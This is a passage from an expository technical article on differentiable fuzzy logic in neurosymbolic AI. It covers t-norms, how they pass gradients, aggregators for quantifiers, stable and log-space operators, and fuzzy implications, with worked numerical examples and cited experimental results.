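# Differentiable fuzzy logic and learnable rule weights in neural networks

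## Logical rules, degrees of truth and gradients

Differentiable fuzzy logic is a family of methods in neurosymbolic AI, the branch of research that combines neural networks with symbolic logic. A neural network normally learns a task from examples alone, but people often already know simple rules about the task, such as "dogs are animals" or "papers usually cite papers on their own topic." These methods translate such a rule into a smooth function of the network's outputs. The usual training procedure can then use the rule alongside the examples, or an extra layer of the network can apply it to each prediction. Since most of these rules have exceptions, many systems give each rule a weight, and some learn the weights from data.

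### One rule and its parts

A standard toy example is the rule "a smoker's friend smokes". In first-order logic, the logic of objects and their relations, it reads:

for all x and y: Smokes(x) ∧ Friends(x, y) → Smokes(y)

∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". Smokes and Friends are predicates, which are names for a property of one object or a relation between several. The variables x and y stand for any two people. A predicate with its arguments filled in, such as Smokes(x), is an atom, the smallest statement that can be true or false. A literal is an atom or a negated atom, such as ¬Smokes(x). The antecedent is the part of the rule before the arrow, and the consequent is the part after it.

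An if–then statement fails in only one case, when the antecedent is true and the consequent false. So the rule holds whenever x does not smoke, or x and y are not friends, or y smokes. With ∨ for "or", that gives:

¬Smokes(x) ∨ ¬Friends(x, y) ∨ Smokes(y)

A clause is several literals joined by "or". Richardson and Domingos point out in *Markov Logic Networks* that a mechanical sequence of steps turns any set of first-order formulas into clauses, so a system that accepts only clauses is less restrictive than one might expect.

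The clause applies to any two people x and y. Replacing x with Anna and y with Bob gives a grounding, a statement about two definite people that a network can get right or wrong. Two people yield four groundings, including those in which x and y are the same person, and n people yield n². *Logic Tensor Networks* (Serafini and d'Avila Garcez, 2016) uses the same rule on a toy data set of fourteen people, which gives 196 groundings. The paper calls the replacement of variables "instantiation" and uses "grounding" for the assignment of vectors and numbers to logical symbols. Groundings can share atoms. Smokes(Bob) appears in every grounding where Bob is the friend and in every one where he is the smoker, so changing the truth value of that atom can satisfy some groundings and violate others.

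### Why true and false are not enough

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these to reduce the loss, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are. Gradient descent finds how fast the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes these derivatives by working backward from the loss, using the chain rule to multiply the derivatives of successive steps. If any derivative along a path is zero, that path contributes nothing to the gradients of earlier parameters.

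Ordinary logic gives a network no useful gradient. Suppose a network outputs 0.9 for Smokes(Anna), 0.8 for Friends(Anna, Bob) and 0.3 for Smokes(Bob). These round to true, true and false, so the grounding Smokes(Anna) ∧ Friends(Anna, Bob) → Smokes(Bob) is false. If the last output rises to 0.31, it still rounds to false and the grounding stays false. The grounding's truth value jumps when that output crosses 0.5, where it has no derivative, and its derivative is zero everywhere else. A loss built this way would show that the network breaks the rule, but not how to change its outputs to fix this.

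The repair is to stop rounding. Fuzzy logic, which logicians use to reason about vague notions such as "tall", gives each statement a truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true) and computes the truth value of a compound statement from those of its parts. If the functions that do the computing are differentiable, then, as van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, spell out, the chain rule runs from the truth of the rule back to each ground atom, and from each atom back to the parameters:

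∂loss/∂parameter = sum over ground atoms of (∂loss/∂atom) × (∂atom/∂parameter)

The first factor comes from the logic. The second is ordinary backpropagation.

Most networks already produce numbers that can serve as degrees of truth. The last step of a yes/no classifier is usually the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any real number z to a number between 0 and 1. For example, σ(0) is 0.5, σ(2) is about 0.88 and σ(−2) is about 0.12. The input z is called the logit, or preactivation, and can be recovered from the output p as z = ln(p/(1 − p)), so an output of 0.9 corresponds to a logit of about 2.2. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. An output near 0 or 1 therefore changes very little when its logit changes, even if the output is wrong.

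### "And", "or" and "not" between 0 and 1

For "not", nearly everyone uses 1 − a. For "and" there is more freedom. Any function T that takes two truth values and returns one counts as a t-norm (short for triangular norm) if it has four properties:

- Commutativity: T(a, b) = T(b, a).
- Associativity: T(a, T(b, c)) = T(T(a, b), c).
- Monotonicity: if b₁ ≤ b₂, then T(a, b₁) ≤ T(a, b₂).
- Neutrality of 1: T(1, a) = a.

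The t-norm axioms determine the value of T whenever both inputs are 0 or 1. Neutrality gives T(1, 1) = 1 and T(1, 0) = 0, and monotonicity then forces T(0, 0) = 0, so every t-norm agrees with ordinary "and" when its inputs are exactly true or false. Monotonicity also means that T(a, b) can be no larger than T(a, 1), which is a, and by the same argument no larger than b, so a conjunction is never truer than its less true input. Associativity means that longer conjunctions don't need brackets.

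By De Morgan's law, "a or b" means the same as "not (not a and not b)", so "or" can be defined from "and". In numbers, S(a, b) = 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b), and a function S built this way is called a t-conorm. The table gives the three basic pairs and their values at a = 0.7 and b = 0.6, where the negations are 0.3 and 0.4.

| Name | "And" (t-norm) | At 0.7 and 0.6 | "Or" (t-conorm) | At 0.7 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
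| Gödel (minimum) | min(a, b) | 0.6 | max(a, b) | 0.7 |
| Product | a · b | 0.42 | a + b − a · b | 0.88 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | 0.3 | min(a + b, 1) | 1 |

The results differ widely for such moderate inputs. Gödel's "and" returns the smaller value, which is the most any t-norm can return, given the ceiling above. The product multiplies the two values, as if they were probabilities of independent events. Łukasiewicz's "and" adds up the shortfalls from full truth, so 0.7 and 0.6, which fall short by 0.3 and 0.4, give a conjunction that falls short by 0.7. Its "or" adds the truth values and caps the sum at 1, so the same two inputs give complete truth.

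That generosity is one reason not to read truth values as probabilities, even when they come out of a classifier trained to produce probabilities. Van Krieken and colleagues give a small case. If an event has probability 0.5, then "the event or the same event" also has probability 0.5, but Łukasiewicz's "or" returns 1. (The product version returns 0.75.)

In the Anna and Bob example, the outputs 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 give the clause's three literals truth values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The truth value of the grounding is then 0.3 with Gödel's "or", about 0.50 with the product version and 0.6 with Łukasiewicz's. Raising Smokes(Bob) from 0.3 to 0.4 increases these values to 0.4, about 0.57 and 0.7. Rounding the outputs would have hidden this change. The three operators differ considerably, however, in how they distribute the gradient among the literals.

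The two remaining kinds of function are aggregators and fuzzy implications. An aggregator combines the truth values of many groundings, all 196 in the fourteen-person example, into one value for "for all" or "there exists". The simplest aggregator for "for all" applies a t-norm across the whole list. A fuzzy implication gives a truth value to "if a then c" directly. Rewriting the rule as a clause, as above, is equivalent to choosing one of several possible implications.

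### Where a rule can act

Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI*, describe the field's approach as controlling a system's architecture or its loss function. For fuzzy rules, the main practical choice is between these two.

A rule loss is a term in the training objective that grows as the network violates the rules. If t is the truth value of a rule and w its weight, a simple version is:

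total loss = loss on labelled examples + w · (1 − t)

The second term needs no labels, so it can use unlabelled data. Van Krieken and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of two objects. The network assigns a value of 0.9 to the first object being a chair, 0.95 to the second being part of the first, 0.5 to the second being a cushion and 0.1 to the second being an armrest. For the rule that parts of a chair are cushions or armrests, with product operators, the derivative with the largest absolute value is the one for "the second object is a cushion". A person who knew only the rule would probably make the same correction.

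A rule loss acts only during training, by shaping the network's parameters, so the trained network may still violate the rule on new inputs. Sacca', Diligenti and Gori (2013) saw this as a gap in their earlier method, which used rules only during training in the hope that the parameters would encode them. They extended the method to apply the rules at test time as well, and report better results than the leading classifiers of the time on several text categorization tasks.

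A rule layer is a part of the network that adjusts the outputs of earlier layers to satisfy the rules better. Given truth values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 for Anna and Bob, such a layer might raise Smokes(Bob) and lower the other two a little. It adjusts every prediction, including predictions about people who never appeared in training. However, the layer requires groundings at prediction time, whereas a network trained with a rule loss doesn't use the rules after training. A system can combine a rule layer with a rule loss.

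### Why rules need weights

Richardson and Domingos note that the rules in their example, such as "a smoker's friend smokes", are false as statements about everybody but still carry useful information, since teenage friends do tend to have similar smoking habits. They add that in most domains it is very hard to think of a non-trivial rule that always holds. In the toy data of Serafini and d'Avila Garcez, person a smokes, a and b are friends, and b does not smoke. These facts contradict the rule, and in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

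A rule weight is a number that sets how strongly one rule acts. Developers can set it by hand, either from experience or by testing several values on data held back from training, or the system can learn it. Learning the weight is fairly natural in a rule layer, because the weight is used to compute the prediction, so backpropagation from labelled examples can adjust it like any other parameter. A weight in a rule loss has no such direct link to the labels, because it multiplies a penalty and does not itself change any prediction.

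### A short history

The idea of expressing logic in networks is as old as artificial neurons; Tran and colleagues trace it to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes KBANN, an influential system that translates rules into a network's connections and then trains the network. For the rule "A if B, C, D and not E", the unit for A receives connections of strength 4 from B, C and D and of strength −4 from E, and subtracts a threshold of 10. When B, C and D are on and E is off, the sum is 12 − 10 = 2 and the sigmoid gives 0.88; one wrong input lowers the sum to −2 and the output to 0.12. Backpropagation then adjusts all the strengths. One test was to recognize promoters, short DNA sequences that precede genes. The starting rules, taken from the biological literature, recognized none of the 53 promoters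 in the data, but networks that started from them did better on unseen sequences than the learning methods that used examples alone. The networks' initial answers were confident, and the flat ends of the sigmoid made them hard to correct, so Towell and Shavlik changed the loss function. KBANN's rules could not contain variables, so they could not express general statements such as "a smoker's friend smokes".

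Markov logic networks, which Richardson and Domingos published in 2006, added variables and explicit weights. Their atoms are strictly true or false, and each rule's weight makes a state of the world more or less probable according to how many of the rule's groundings hold in it. With infinite weights, they reduce to ordinary logic (Domingos and Lowd, 2019, *Unifying Logical and Statistical AI with Markov Logic*). Semantic-Based Regularization instead uses fuzzy logic to turn first-order rules into constraints on learning (Diligenti, Gori and Saccà, 2017, *Semantic-based regularization for learning and inference*). *Learning efficiently in semantic based regularization* (Diligenti, Gori and Scoca, 2016) replaced the framework's kernel machines with neural networks. In the same year, Serafini and d'Avila Garcez introduced Logic Tensor Networks, where each predicate is a small neural network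 ending in a sigmoid and training makes the clauses as true as possible.

Both of those systems put the rules in the training objective. In *Knowledge Enhanced Neural Networks*, Daniele and Serafini (2019) instead put them in a final layer with one learnable weight per clause. They report that the trained network ignores clauses that the training data contradict.

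## How "and", "or" and quantifiers pass on a learning signal

In the Anna and Bob example, the literals ¬Smokes(Anna), ¬Friends(Anna, Bob) and Smokes(Bob) have truth values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The partial derivative of the clause with respect to a literal is the rate at which the clause's truth value rises as that literal's value rises and the others stay fixed. The three derivatives are 0, 0 and 1 for Gödel's "or", 0.56, 0.63 and 0.72 for the product "or", and all 1 for Łukasiewicz's. A training step with Gödel's "or" would therefore raise only Smokes(Bob), while the other two would also lower Smokes(Anna) and Friends(Anna, Bob).

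### Derivatives of "and" and "or"

Gödel's "and" is min(a, b), which has a derivative of 1 with respect to the smaller input and 0 with respect to the larger. The product "and" is a · b, so its derivative with respect to each input is the value of the other input. Łukasiewicz's "and" is max(a + b − 1, 0), which has a derivative of 1 with respect to both inputs if a + b is above 1, and 0 if it is below.

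Two other kinds of t-norm come up often. The Yager family has an adjustable exponent p, usually at least 1:

T(a, b) = max(1 − ((1 − a)ᵖ + (1 − b)ᵖ)^(1/p), 0)

With p = 1 this is Łukasiewicz's "and", and as p grows it approaches Gödel's. With p = 2 it is 1 minus the straight-line distance from the point (a, b) to complete truth at (1, 1), with a floor at 0. Above the floor, the derivative with respect to a is

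(1 − a)^(p − 1) · ((1 − a)ᵖ + (1 − b)ᵖ)^(1/p − 1)

For p = 2, the derivative with respect to a is 1 − a divided by the distance from (a, b) to (1, 1), so the lower input gets the larger derivative. The nilpotent minimum equals min(a, b) if a + b is above 1, and 0 otherwise. Its derivatives match Gödel's in the first case and are zero in the second.

The table gives the derivatives with respect to a and b at two points.

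| "And" | At a = 0.7, b = 0.6 | At a = 0.1, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Product | 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.2 and 0.1 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Yager, p = 2 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0 and 0 |
| Nilpotent minimum | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

At 0.1 and 0.2 the conjunction is far from true, but three of the five operators have a derivative of zero there, so a network that should make it true gets no learning signal. This problem is called a vanishing gradient, which means that the derivative is zero over a whole region of inputs. A zero at a single point doesn't count, since training is unlikely to land exactly there. With two inputs, Łukasiewicz's "and" and the nilpotent minimum have zero derivative on half of the square of possible values. The drastic product is the extreme case, because it is 0 unless one input is exactly 1. A sigmoid never quite outputs 1, so this operator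 is useless for training.

The product never goes flat in this way, but its derivatives are smaller at a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 than at a = 0.7 and b = 0.6, because raising a does little for a · b while b is low. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that this is a poor learning strategy, since the derivatives are smallest when the conjunction is most clearly false. The sigmoid weakens the signal further. At a = 0.1 its slope is 0.09, so the derivative with respect to the logit behind a is 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018. Longer conjunctions also shrink the signal. With ten inputs at 0.5, each derivative is 0.5⁹, or about 0.002.

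Gödel's operators have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Their derivatives are always 0 or 1, so the signal doesn't fade as it passes through a long formula. But they are single-passing, meaning that at most one input gets a nonzero derivative. Any combination of single-passing functions is also single-passing, so a formula built from minimum, maximum and negation sends its whole signal to one atom, no matter how many atoms it contains. The computer still has to evaluate all the others to find that atom. The choice can also be arbitrary, since changing one input from 0.499 to 0.501 may reverse the direction of the update.

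Of the five operators, only the product always increases when either input increases, provided the other input is above 0. Researchers call this kind of responsiveness "shadow-lifting", and *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) presents a logic outside the fuzzy family that has it.

The derivatives of "or" need no separate calculation. Since S(a, b) = 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b), the derivatives of "or" at a and b equal those of "and" at 1 − a and 1 − b. The last column of the table therefore also describes "or" at 0.9 and 0.8, where a zero derivative does less harm because the disjunction is already nearly true. For the product version, the derivative with respect to a is 1 − b: the less true b is, the harder the push on a. That is sensible, since at least one of the two should be true. Łukasiewicz's "or" goes flat as soon as a + b reaches 1, and two inputs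 of 0.5 are enough for that, so learning can stop with neither statement settled. (If–then rules that have been rewritten as clauses inherit all this.)

### Getting stuck with three atoms

Van Krieken and colleagues tried gradient descent on very small formulas, with random starting values for three atoms. One formula was (a or b) and (not a or c), with Gödel operators. Suppose a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1. The truth value of the formula is min(max(0.4, 0.2), max(0.6, 0.1)) = 0.4. This value comes from a, so gradient descent raises a. Once a passes 0.5, "not a" becomes the smaller side and a falls again. It keeps moving back and forth around 0.5 forever, while b and c never change, although raising either one far enough would allow the formula to become fully true. Gradient descent reached a global optimum from 88.8% of the starts. This is close to the 87.5% expected for very small steps,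 since the bad starting points fill exactly one eighth of the cube of possible values.

The reported success rate for Łukasiewicz operators is 83.5%, but it is for a different formula, (a and b) or (c and not a), where failures have a different cause. If a + b is below 1 and c is below a, both conjunctions have a truth value of 0 and a derivative of 0, so learning does not change a, b or c. This happens for one sixth of the cube of possible starting values. Gödel operators always succeed on this second formula, so the two percentages can't be used to rank the operators.

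### "For all" over many groundings

Applying a t-norm to a whole list of groundings makes the flat regions much larger. The Łukasiewicz t-norm passes on a signal only if the shortfalls of all n groundings from full truth add up to less than 1, which means their average truth value must exceed (n − 1)/n. For the 196 groundings in the fourteen-person example, the average must exceed 0.995, at which point there is hardly anything left to learn.

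A general way to compare the operators is by how often they have a usable gradient when each of the n inputs is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

| Aggregator | Share of inputs with a usable gradient | n = 2 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 1/n! | 50% | 0.00003% |
| Nilpotent | 1/2^(n − 1) | 50% | 0.2% |
| Yager, p = 2 | π^(n/2) / (2ⁿ · Γ(n/2 + 1)) | 79% | 0.25% |

All three formulas are volumes. For Łukasiewicz, the shortfalls must add up to less than 1, which describes a corner of the n-dimensional cube with volume 1/n!. For Yager with p = 2, the squares of the shortfalls must add up to less than 1, which describes the part of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1 where every coordinate is positive, or 1/2ⁿ of the ball. (Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, with Γ(k + 1) = k! for whole k.) For the nilpotent aggregator, the two lowest inputs must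 add up to more than 1. That happens if all inputs are above 0.5, which has probability 1/2ⁿ, or if the lowest is some m below 0.5 and all the others are above 1 − m, which also has probability 1/2ⁿ.

The outputs of a real network are not spread evenly over the cube, so these shares are only a guide, but they suggest that long rules are hard to learn from. *Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) found such difficulty when training a network to recognize symbols in sequences of images, using only a label for whether each sequence obeyed rules such as "if A occurs, B must eventually follow". With one rule and two classes of image, Gödel, product and Łukasiewicz operators all gave at least 94.9% accuracy on the symbols. With four rules and eight classes, accuracy fell to 89.2% with product, 37.6% with Łukasiewicz and 19.9% with Gödel.

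In that experiment, the network's only labels reached it through the rules, so when the gradient vanished, it had nothing else to learn from. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) reports that adding the rules as an extra term in the loss instead largely gets around vanishing derivatives, because the network's predictions still receive a direct signal. The product was generally the best fuzzy choice there too.

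The minimum has a usable gradient for every n, but all of it goes to the least true grounding, which may be an exception to the rule. Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of "all ravens are black" and a raven painted red. If the network correctly recognizes the red raven, its grounding has the lowest truth value. The entire gradient then pushes the network to change a correct prediction, and the thousand other birds in the batch contribute nothing.

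The plain product can make derivatives very small. The derivative with respect to one grounding is the product of all the others, so if 196 groundings each have a truth value of 0.9, each derivative is 0.9¹⁹⁵, or about one billionth. With enough groundings or low enough values, the computer rounds the product to zero.

### Logarithms and means

One repair is to take the logarithm of the product. The logarithm always increases with its input, so the same network outputs maximize both, and it turns the product into a sum:

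log-product = ln x₁ + ln x₂ + … + ln xₙ

The derivative with respect to xᵢ is 1/xᵢ, which no longer depends on the other groundings and is largest where the truth value is lowest.

Maximizing the log-product is the same as training with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, as if every grounding had the label "true". For an example with that label, to which the network gives the value x, cross-entropy is −ln x. The factor 1/x in the gradient grows very large as x approaches 0, but if x is the output of a sigmoid, multiplying by the sigmoid's slope x(1 − x) leaves 1 − x. The gradient with respect to the logit is therefore close to 1 when the output is badly wrong, and fades as the output approaches 1.

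The log-product ranges from minus infinity to 0, so another fuzzy operator can't use it as a truth value. It works when "for all" is the outermost part of a formula, but not for "either every u has property P or every v has property Q".

A second repair starts from Yager's aggregator. Its flat region comes from the floor at 0. Without the floor the result can be as low as 1 − n^(1/p), but averaging the shortfalls instead of adding them brings it back between 0 and 1. This is the generalized mean error:

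A(x₁, …, xₙ) = 1 − ((1/n) · Σ(1 − xᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the formula gives the average truth value, and its derivative with respect to each grounding is 1/n. With p = 2, it gives 1 minus the root-mean-square error, a common loss for predicting quantities. As p grows, the result approaches the minimum, so a larger p gives more weight to the groundings with the lowest truth values.

To compare the aggregators, take ten groundings, nine with a truth value of 0.9 and one with 0.1:

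| "For all" | Value | Derivative for the low grounding | Derivative for each other grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Log-product | −3.25 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Mean error, p = 1 | 0.82 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mean error, p = 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The logarithm changes the size of the product's gradient but not its direction. Each operator gives the low grounding the same gradient whether it is a mistake or a real exception, such as a red raven. With the log-product and the mean error with p = 2, that gradient is nine times as large as the gradient for each of the other groundings, which is appropriate only if the low grounding is a mistake. Using p = 1 reduces the harm from an exception but also corrects a real mistake less.

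"There exists" needs different treatment because one true grounding is enough to satisfy it. The maximum is a reasonable choice because it reinforces the most convincing candidate, though it ignores the others. With Łukasiewicz's version, eleven objects with a truth value of 0.1 each make the statement completely true, so learning stops even though no object is a good candidate. The product version, 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₙ), has the derivative Π_{j≠i}(1 − xⱼ) with respect to xᵢ. This doesn't depend on xᵢ, so when all the values are low, training raises them all about equally.

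Removing the cap at 1 from Yager's "or" and averaging gives the generalized mean:

E(x₁, …, xₙ) = ((1/n) · Σxᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

The derivative of the generalized mean with respect to xᵢ is proportional to xᵢ^(p − 1), so when p is above 1, the largest inputs receive the largest gradients. When p = 1, the generalized mean is the ordinary average, and "there exists" becomes indistinguishable from "for all". Its drawback is that it reaches 1 only if every input is 1. If one input out of ten is 1 and the rest are 0, the value is 0.32 with p = 2 and 0.68 with p = 6.

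### Numerically stable operators

Even these operators fail at some extreme inputs. The product "and" has zero derivatives when both inputs are exactly 0, and the product "or" has zero derivatives when both are exactly 1. The derivative of a generalized mean contains a sum raised to the power 1/p − 1, which is negative for p above 1, so this factor grows without limit as the sum approaches 0. For the mean error, this happens when training has succeeded and all the groundings are nearly true. A computer that multiplies the factors one at a time may then get infinity times zero.

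In a 2020 paper on Logic Tensor Networks with Samy Badreddine and Michael Spranger, Serafini and d'Avila Garcez keep the inputs away from the edges by squeezing them slightly before applying an operator. For a small positive ε, they use two functions:

- π₀(a) = (1 − ε)a + ε, which keeps values above 0, for "and" and for the generalized mean;
- π₁(a) = (1 − ε)a, which keeps values below 1, for "or" and for the generalized mean error.

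The stable operators are slightly less exact as logic. The stable "and" of a and 1 is (1 − ε)a + ε instead of a, so it is no longer a t-norm. The change also does little to strengthen weak gradients. When both inputs are 0, the derivative of the stable "and" is about ε, which is tiny but not zero. The paper calls the stable operators an important practical step, and *sLTN* (2026) still uses such projections, together with smooth approximations of operators that have sharp corners.

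Badreddine, Serafini and Spranger (2023), in *logLTN*, instead carry out the entire calculation with logarithms of truth values. "And" becomes addition, and "for all" becomes the average of the logarithms. For "or" and "there exists" they use a function with the name LogMeanExp:

LME = (1/α) · ln((1/n) · Σ e^(α · ln xᵢ))

Since e^(α · ln x) is x^α, this is the logarithm of the generalized mean with p = α. The more common LogSumExp leaves out the 1/n, so its result can exceed the maximum input, which LogMeanExp never does. For two completely true inputs and α = 1, LogSumExp gives ln 2, which corresponds to a truth value of 2. In their experiments, some log truth values reached 5, which corresponds to truth values of about 150.

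The straightforward formula for "not" in logarithms is ln(1 − σ(z)), where z is the logit, but it can fail numerically. At z = 20, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds σ(z) to 1 and the result is minus infinity, although the correct answer is about −20. The equivalent expression ln σ(z) − z avoids this. That expression works only for atoms, so logLTN first moves every negation in a formula inward until it applies to a single atom. This can change the formula's truth value, because logLTN's "and" and "or" do not exactly follow De Morgan's laws. With the maximum as "or", Badreddine and colleagues prove that the rewritten formula is never truer than the original, so satisfying the rewritten formula also satisfies the original.

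Averaging the logarithms instead of adding them keeps rules with many groundings from outweighing the others. In a sum over 801 groundings, the derivatives with respect to the logarithms add up to 801, while for a "there exists" rule they add up to 1. Badreddine and colleagues show the effect by sorting 801 gene-expression samples into five clusters, using only rules: every sample belongs to a cluster, every cluster contains a sample, and very similar samples belong together. The earlier log-product version did not enforce the rule that every cluster contains a sample, which has only five groundings. It scored 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true cancer types, while logLTN scored 0.71. Replacing the average with a sum lowered logLTN's score to 0.36, and replacing LogMeanExp with the plain maximum lowered it to 0.35.

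The stable operators with p = 2 also scored 0.71 on the clusters, but the same setting failed badly on another task, in which the network had to name objects in pictures and identify which were parts of others. It had labels for 5% of the training data and dozens of rules such as "a cap that is part of something is part of a bottle". Only three of the formulas expressed the labels, and the p = 2 mean treated them as outliers. The network learned to assign objects to types with few rules, such as "background", so it broke few rules but named only 1.9% of the objects correctly, against 34.5% with p = 6 and 55.5% for logLTN. The log-product version reached 53.4%, but logLTN made about a third fewer predictions that broke the rules.

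### Adding noise to Gödel logic

All these repairs spread the gradient over more inputs. *Gradient-Based Optimization on Gödel Logic as Discrete Local Search* (Daniele and van Krieken, 2025) instead keeps the operators that pass the gradient to only one input, and uses the fact that they change one atom at a time.

Gödel logic can be applied to logits, where a positive number means true and a negative number means false. "And" and "or" are still the minimum and maximum, and "not" changes the sign. Rounding the atoms to true or false and then evaluating the formula gives the same answer as evaluating the formula and then rounding the result. This doesn't hold when "and" is the product, because the truth values 0.7 and 0.6 both round to true, but their product, 0.42, rounds to false.

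The Gödel value of a formula made of clauses joined by "and" is the minimum over its clauses, and the value of each clause is the maximum over its literals. If the formula is false, the minimum comes from a false clause, and each gradient step raises that clause's literal closest to true. After enough steps, this literal becomes true. Local search solvers already use this procedure for Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding values that make a formula true. They pick a false clause, flip one of its variables, and repeat.

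Local search can also cycle without reaching a solution. The formula (A or B) and not B has one solution, with A true and B false. Suppose the logits are −2 for A and −1 for B. The first clause is false and B is its larger literal, so B's logit rises. When it becomes positive, the second clause is false and B's logit falls again. A's logit never changes. The same thing happens in the three-atom test above.

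Daniele and van Krieken's remedy, the Gödel Trick, adds fresh random noise to every logit at each training step. The noise sometimes puts A above B, and A then receives the necessary update. If the noise comes from the logistic distribution, a noisy logit is positive with probability σ(z), the probability that the network assigned to the atom. The share of noisy draws that satisfy the formula then estimates the probability that the formula is true if the atoms are independent, which takes a great deal of computation to calculate exactly. However, the method's gradient may differ from the gradient of that probability.

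They tested the method on eleven collections of SAT problems that have solutions, with 100 runs per problem. These are the results for random problems with three literals per clause:

| Operators | Successful runs | Problems solved in at least one of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 2.9% | 6.6% |
| Gödel | 0.9% | 11.5% |
| Gödel with logistic noise | 25.0% | 57.5% |
| Gödel with uniform noise | 74.5% | 99.4% |

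Łukasiewicz operators solved none of the easiest problems, as expected for a conjunction of 91 clauses. On the other ten collections, the product solved no problems and plain Gödel logic solved almost none. Gödel logic with uniform noise solved between 15% and 100% of the problems in eight of those collections and none in the other two. These comparisons are only with other fuzzy operators. Daniele and van Krieken acknowledge that their method lacks the deductive abilities of modern SAT solvers and can still get caught in cycles. When the formula was applied to the outputs of a network that judged Sudoku grids from images, adding noise barely changed accuracy.

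The method can also learn formulas. In *Logic of Hypotheses*, Bizzaro and Daniele (2025) leave gaps in a formula, list several candidates for each gap, and use noisy Gödel logic to learn which candidate to choose. Because the model uses Gödel logic, rounding the learned choices produces an ordinary logical formula that gives the same true-or-false answers as the trained model.

Whether a dense or a sparse gradient is better seems to depend on the task. In *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) first used the rules of simple games to train a network to recognize things such as walls and doors in images of them. The log-product learned these concepts almost perfectly, while Gödel logic failed with every amount of training data, although they didn't try adding noise at this stage. They then froze the network and used gradients to search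 for a sequence of moves that would reach the goal. With noise added to both, Gödel logic solved every case of a sliding puzzle limited to the number of moves in the shortest solution, and the log-product solved 90.4%.

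## How "if–then" rules pass on a learning signal

Suppose a network gives an object a high truth value for Raven and a low one for Black. These outputs violate the rule "all ravens are black", but the rule alone does not settle which of them is wrong. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, list four possible responses:

- Raise Black. The object is a raven, so it must be black. Logicians call this inference modus ponens.
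- Lower Raven. The object is not black, so it can't be a raven. This is modus tollens.
- Do both, and treat the object as something black that isn't a raven.
- Change nothing, because the object is a real exception. White ravens do exist.

When a network's outputs violate the rule "if Raven, then Black," an exception looks the same as a mistake. Changing both outputs assumes two errors where one would explain the violation, so the choice is usually between raising Black and lowering Raven. In a rule loss, the partial derivatives of the fuzzy implication determine that choice.

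### Why lowering "raven" is usually right

Most things are not ravens. Suppose a collection of 10,000 pictures has 10 ravens and 8,000 objects that are neither ravens nor black. If the network mistakes 1% of those 8,000 objects for ravens, it labels 80 objects as non-black ravens. If it also gets the colour wrong for 10% of the real ravens, it adds one more. Lowering the truth value of Raven is then the right correction in 80 of the 81 cases, even though the network is ten times as likely to get a raven's colour wrong as to mistake one of the 8,000 objects for a raven.

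Van Krieken and colleagues connect this imbalance to a puzzle that the philosopher Carl Hempel published in 1945. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven". If examples of a statement support it, and whatever supports a statement also supports its equivalents, then a green apple is evidence that all ravens are black.

Training a network with a loss for the rule "all ravens are black" produces the same oddity that Hempel's paradox describes for evidence. A black raven and a green apple both make the implication completely true, so changing an object's classification from non-black raven to either one improves the loss equally. Suppose one network classifies a thousand objects as black ravens and one as a non-black raven, while another classifies a thousand objects as neither black nor ravens and one as a non-black raven. The rule has the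 same truth value for both networks, although the only object the second network classifies as a raven breaks it.

### Two ways to define "if–then"

A fuzzy implication I(a, c) never rises when a rises and never falls when c rises. It agrees with ordinary logic when each input is 0 or 1, so I(0, 0) = I(1, 1) = 1 and I(1, 0) = 0. Most fuzzy implications in use come from two constructions.

An S-implication applies a t-conorm to the clause form of the rule, "not a, or c":

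I(a, c) = S(1 − a, c)

An R-implication starts from "and" instead. It is the largest truth value b that the rule can have without making "a and the rule" truer than c:

I(a, c) = the largest b for which T(a, b) ≤ c

Logicians call this function the residuum of the t-norm. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) states its defining property: T(a, b) ≤ c exactly when b ≤ I(a, c). It follows that applying modus ponens to a and I(a, c) never gives a truth value above c. For the product t-norm, I(a, c) is the largest b with a · b ≤ c, which is c/a if a is above c and 1 otherwise. For Łukasiewicz's "and", the largest b with a + b − 1 ≤ c is 1 − a + c, capped at 1, which matches the S-implication.

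The table lists five common implications. Raising a makes the rule less true, so the last column gives −∂I/∂a, which measures how strongly training lowers a.

| Implication | Kind | Truth value | Raises c by ∂I/∂c | Lowers a by −∂I/∂a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene-Dienes | S, from Gödel's "or" | max(1 − a, c) | 1 if c > 1 − a, else 0 | 1 if c < 1 − a, else 0 |
| Reichenbach | S, from the product "or" | 1 − a + a · c | a | 1 − c |
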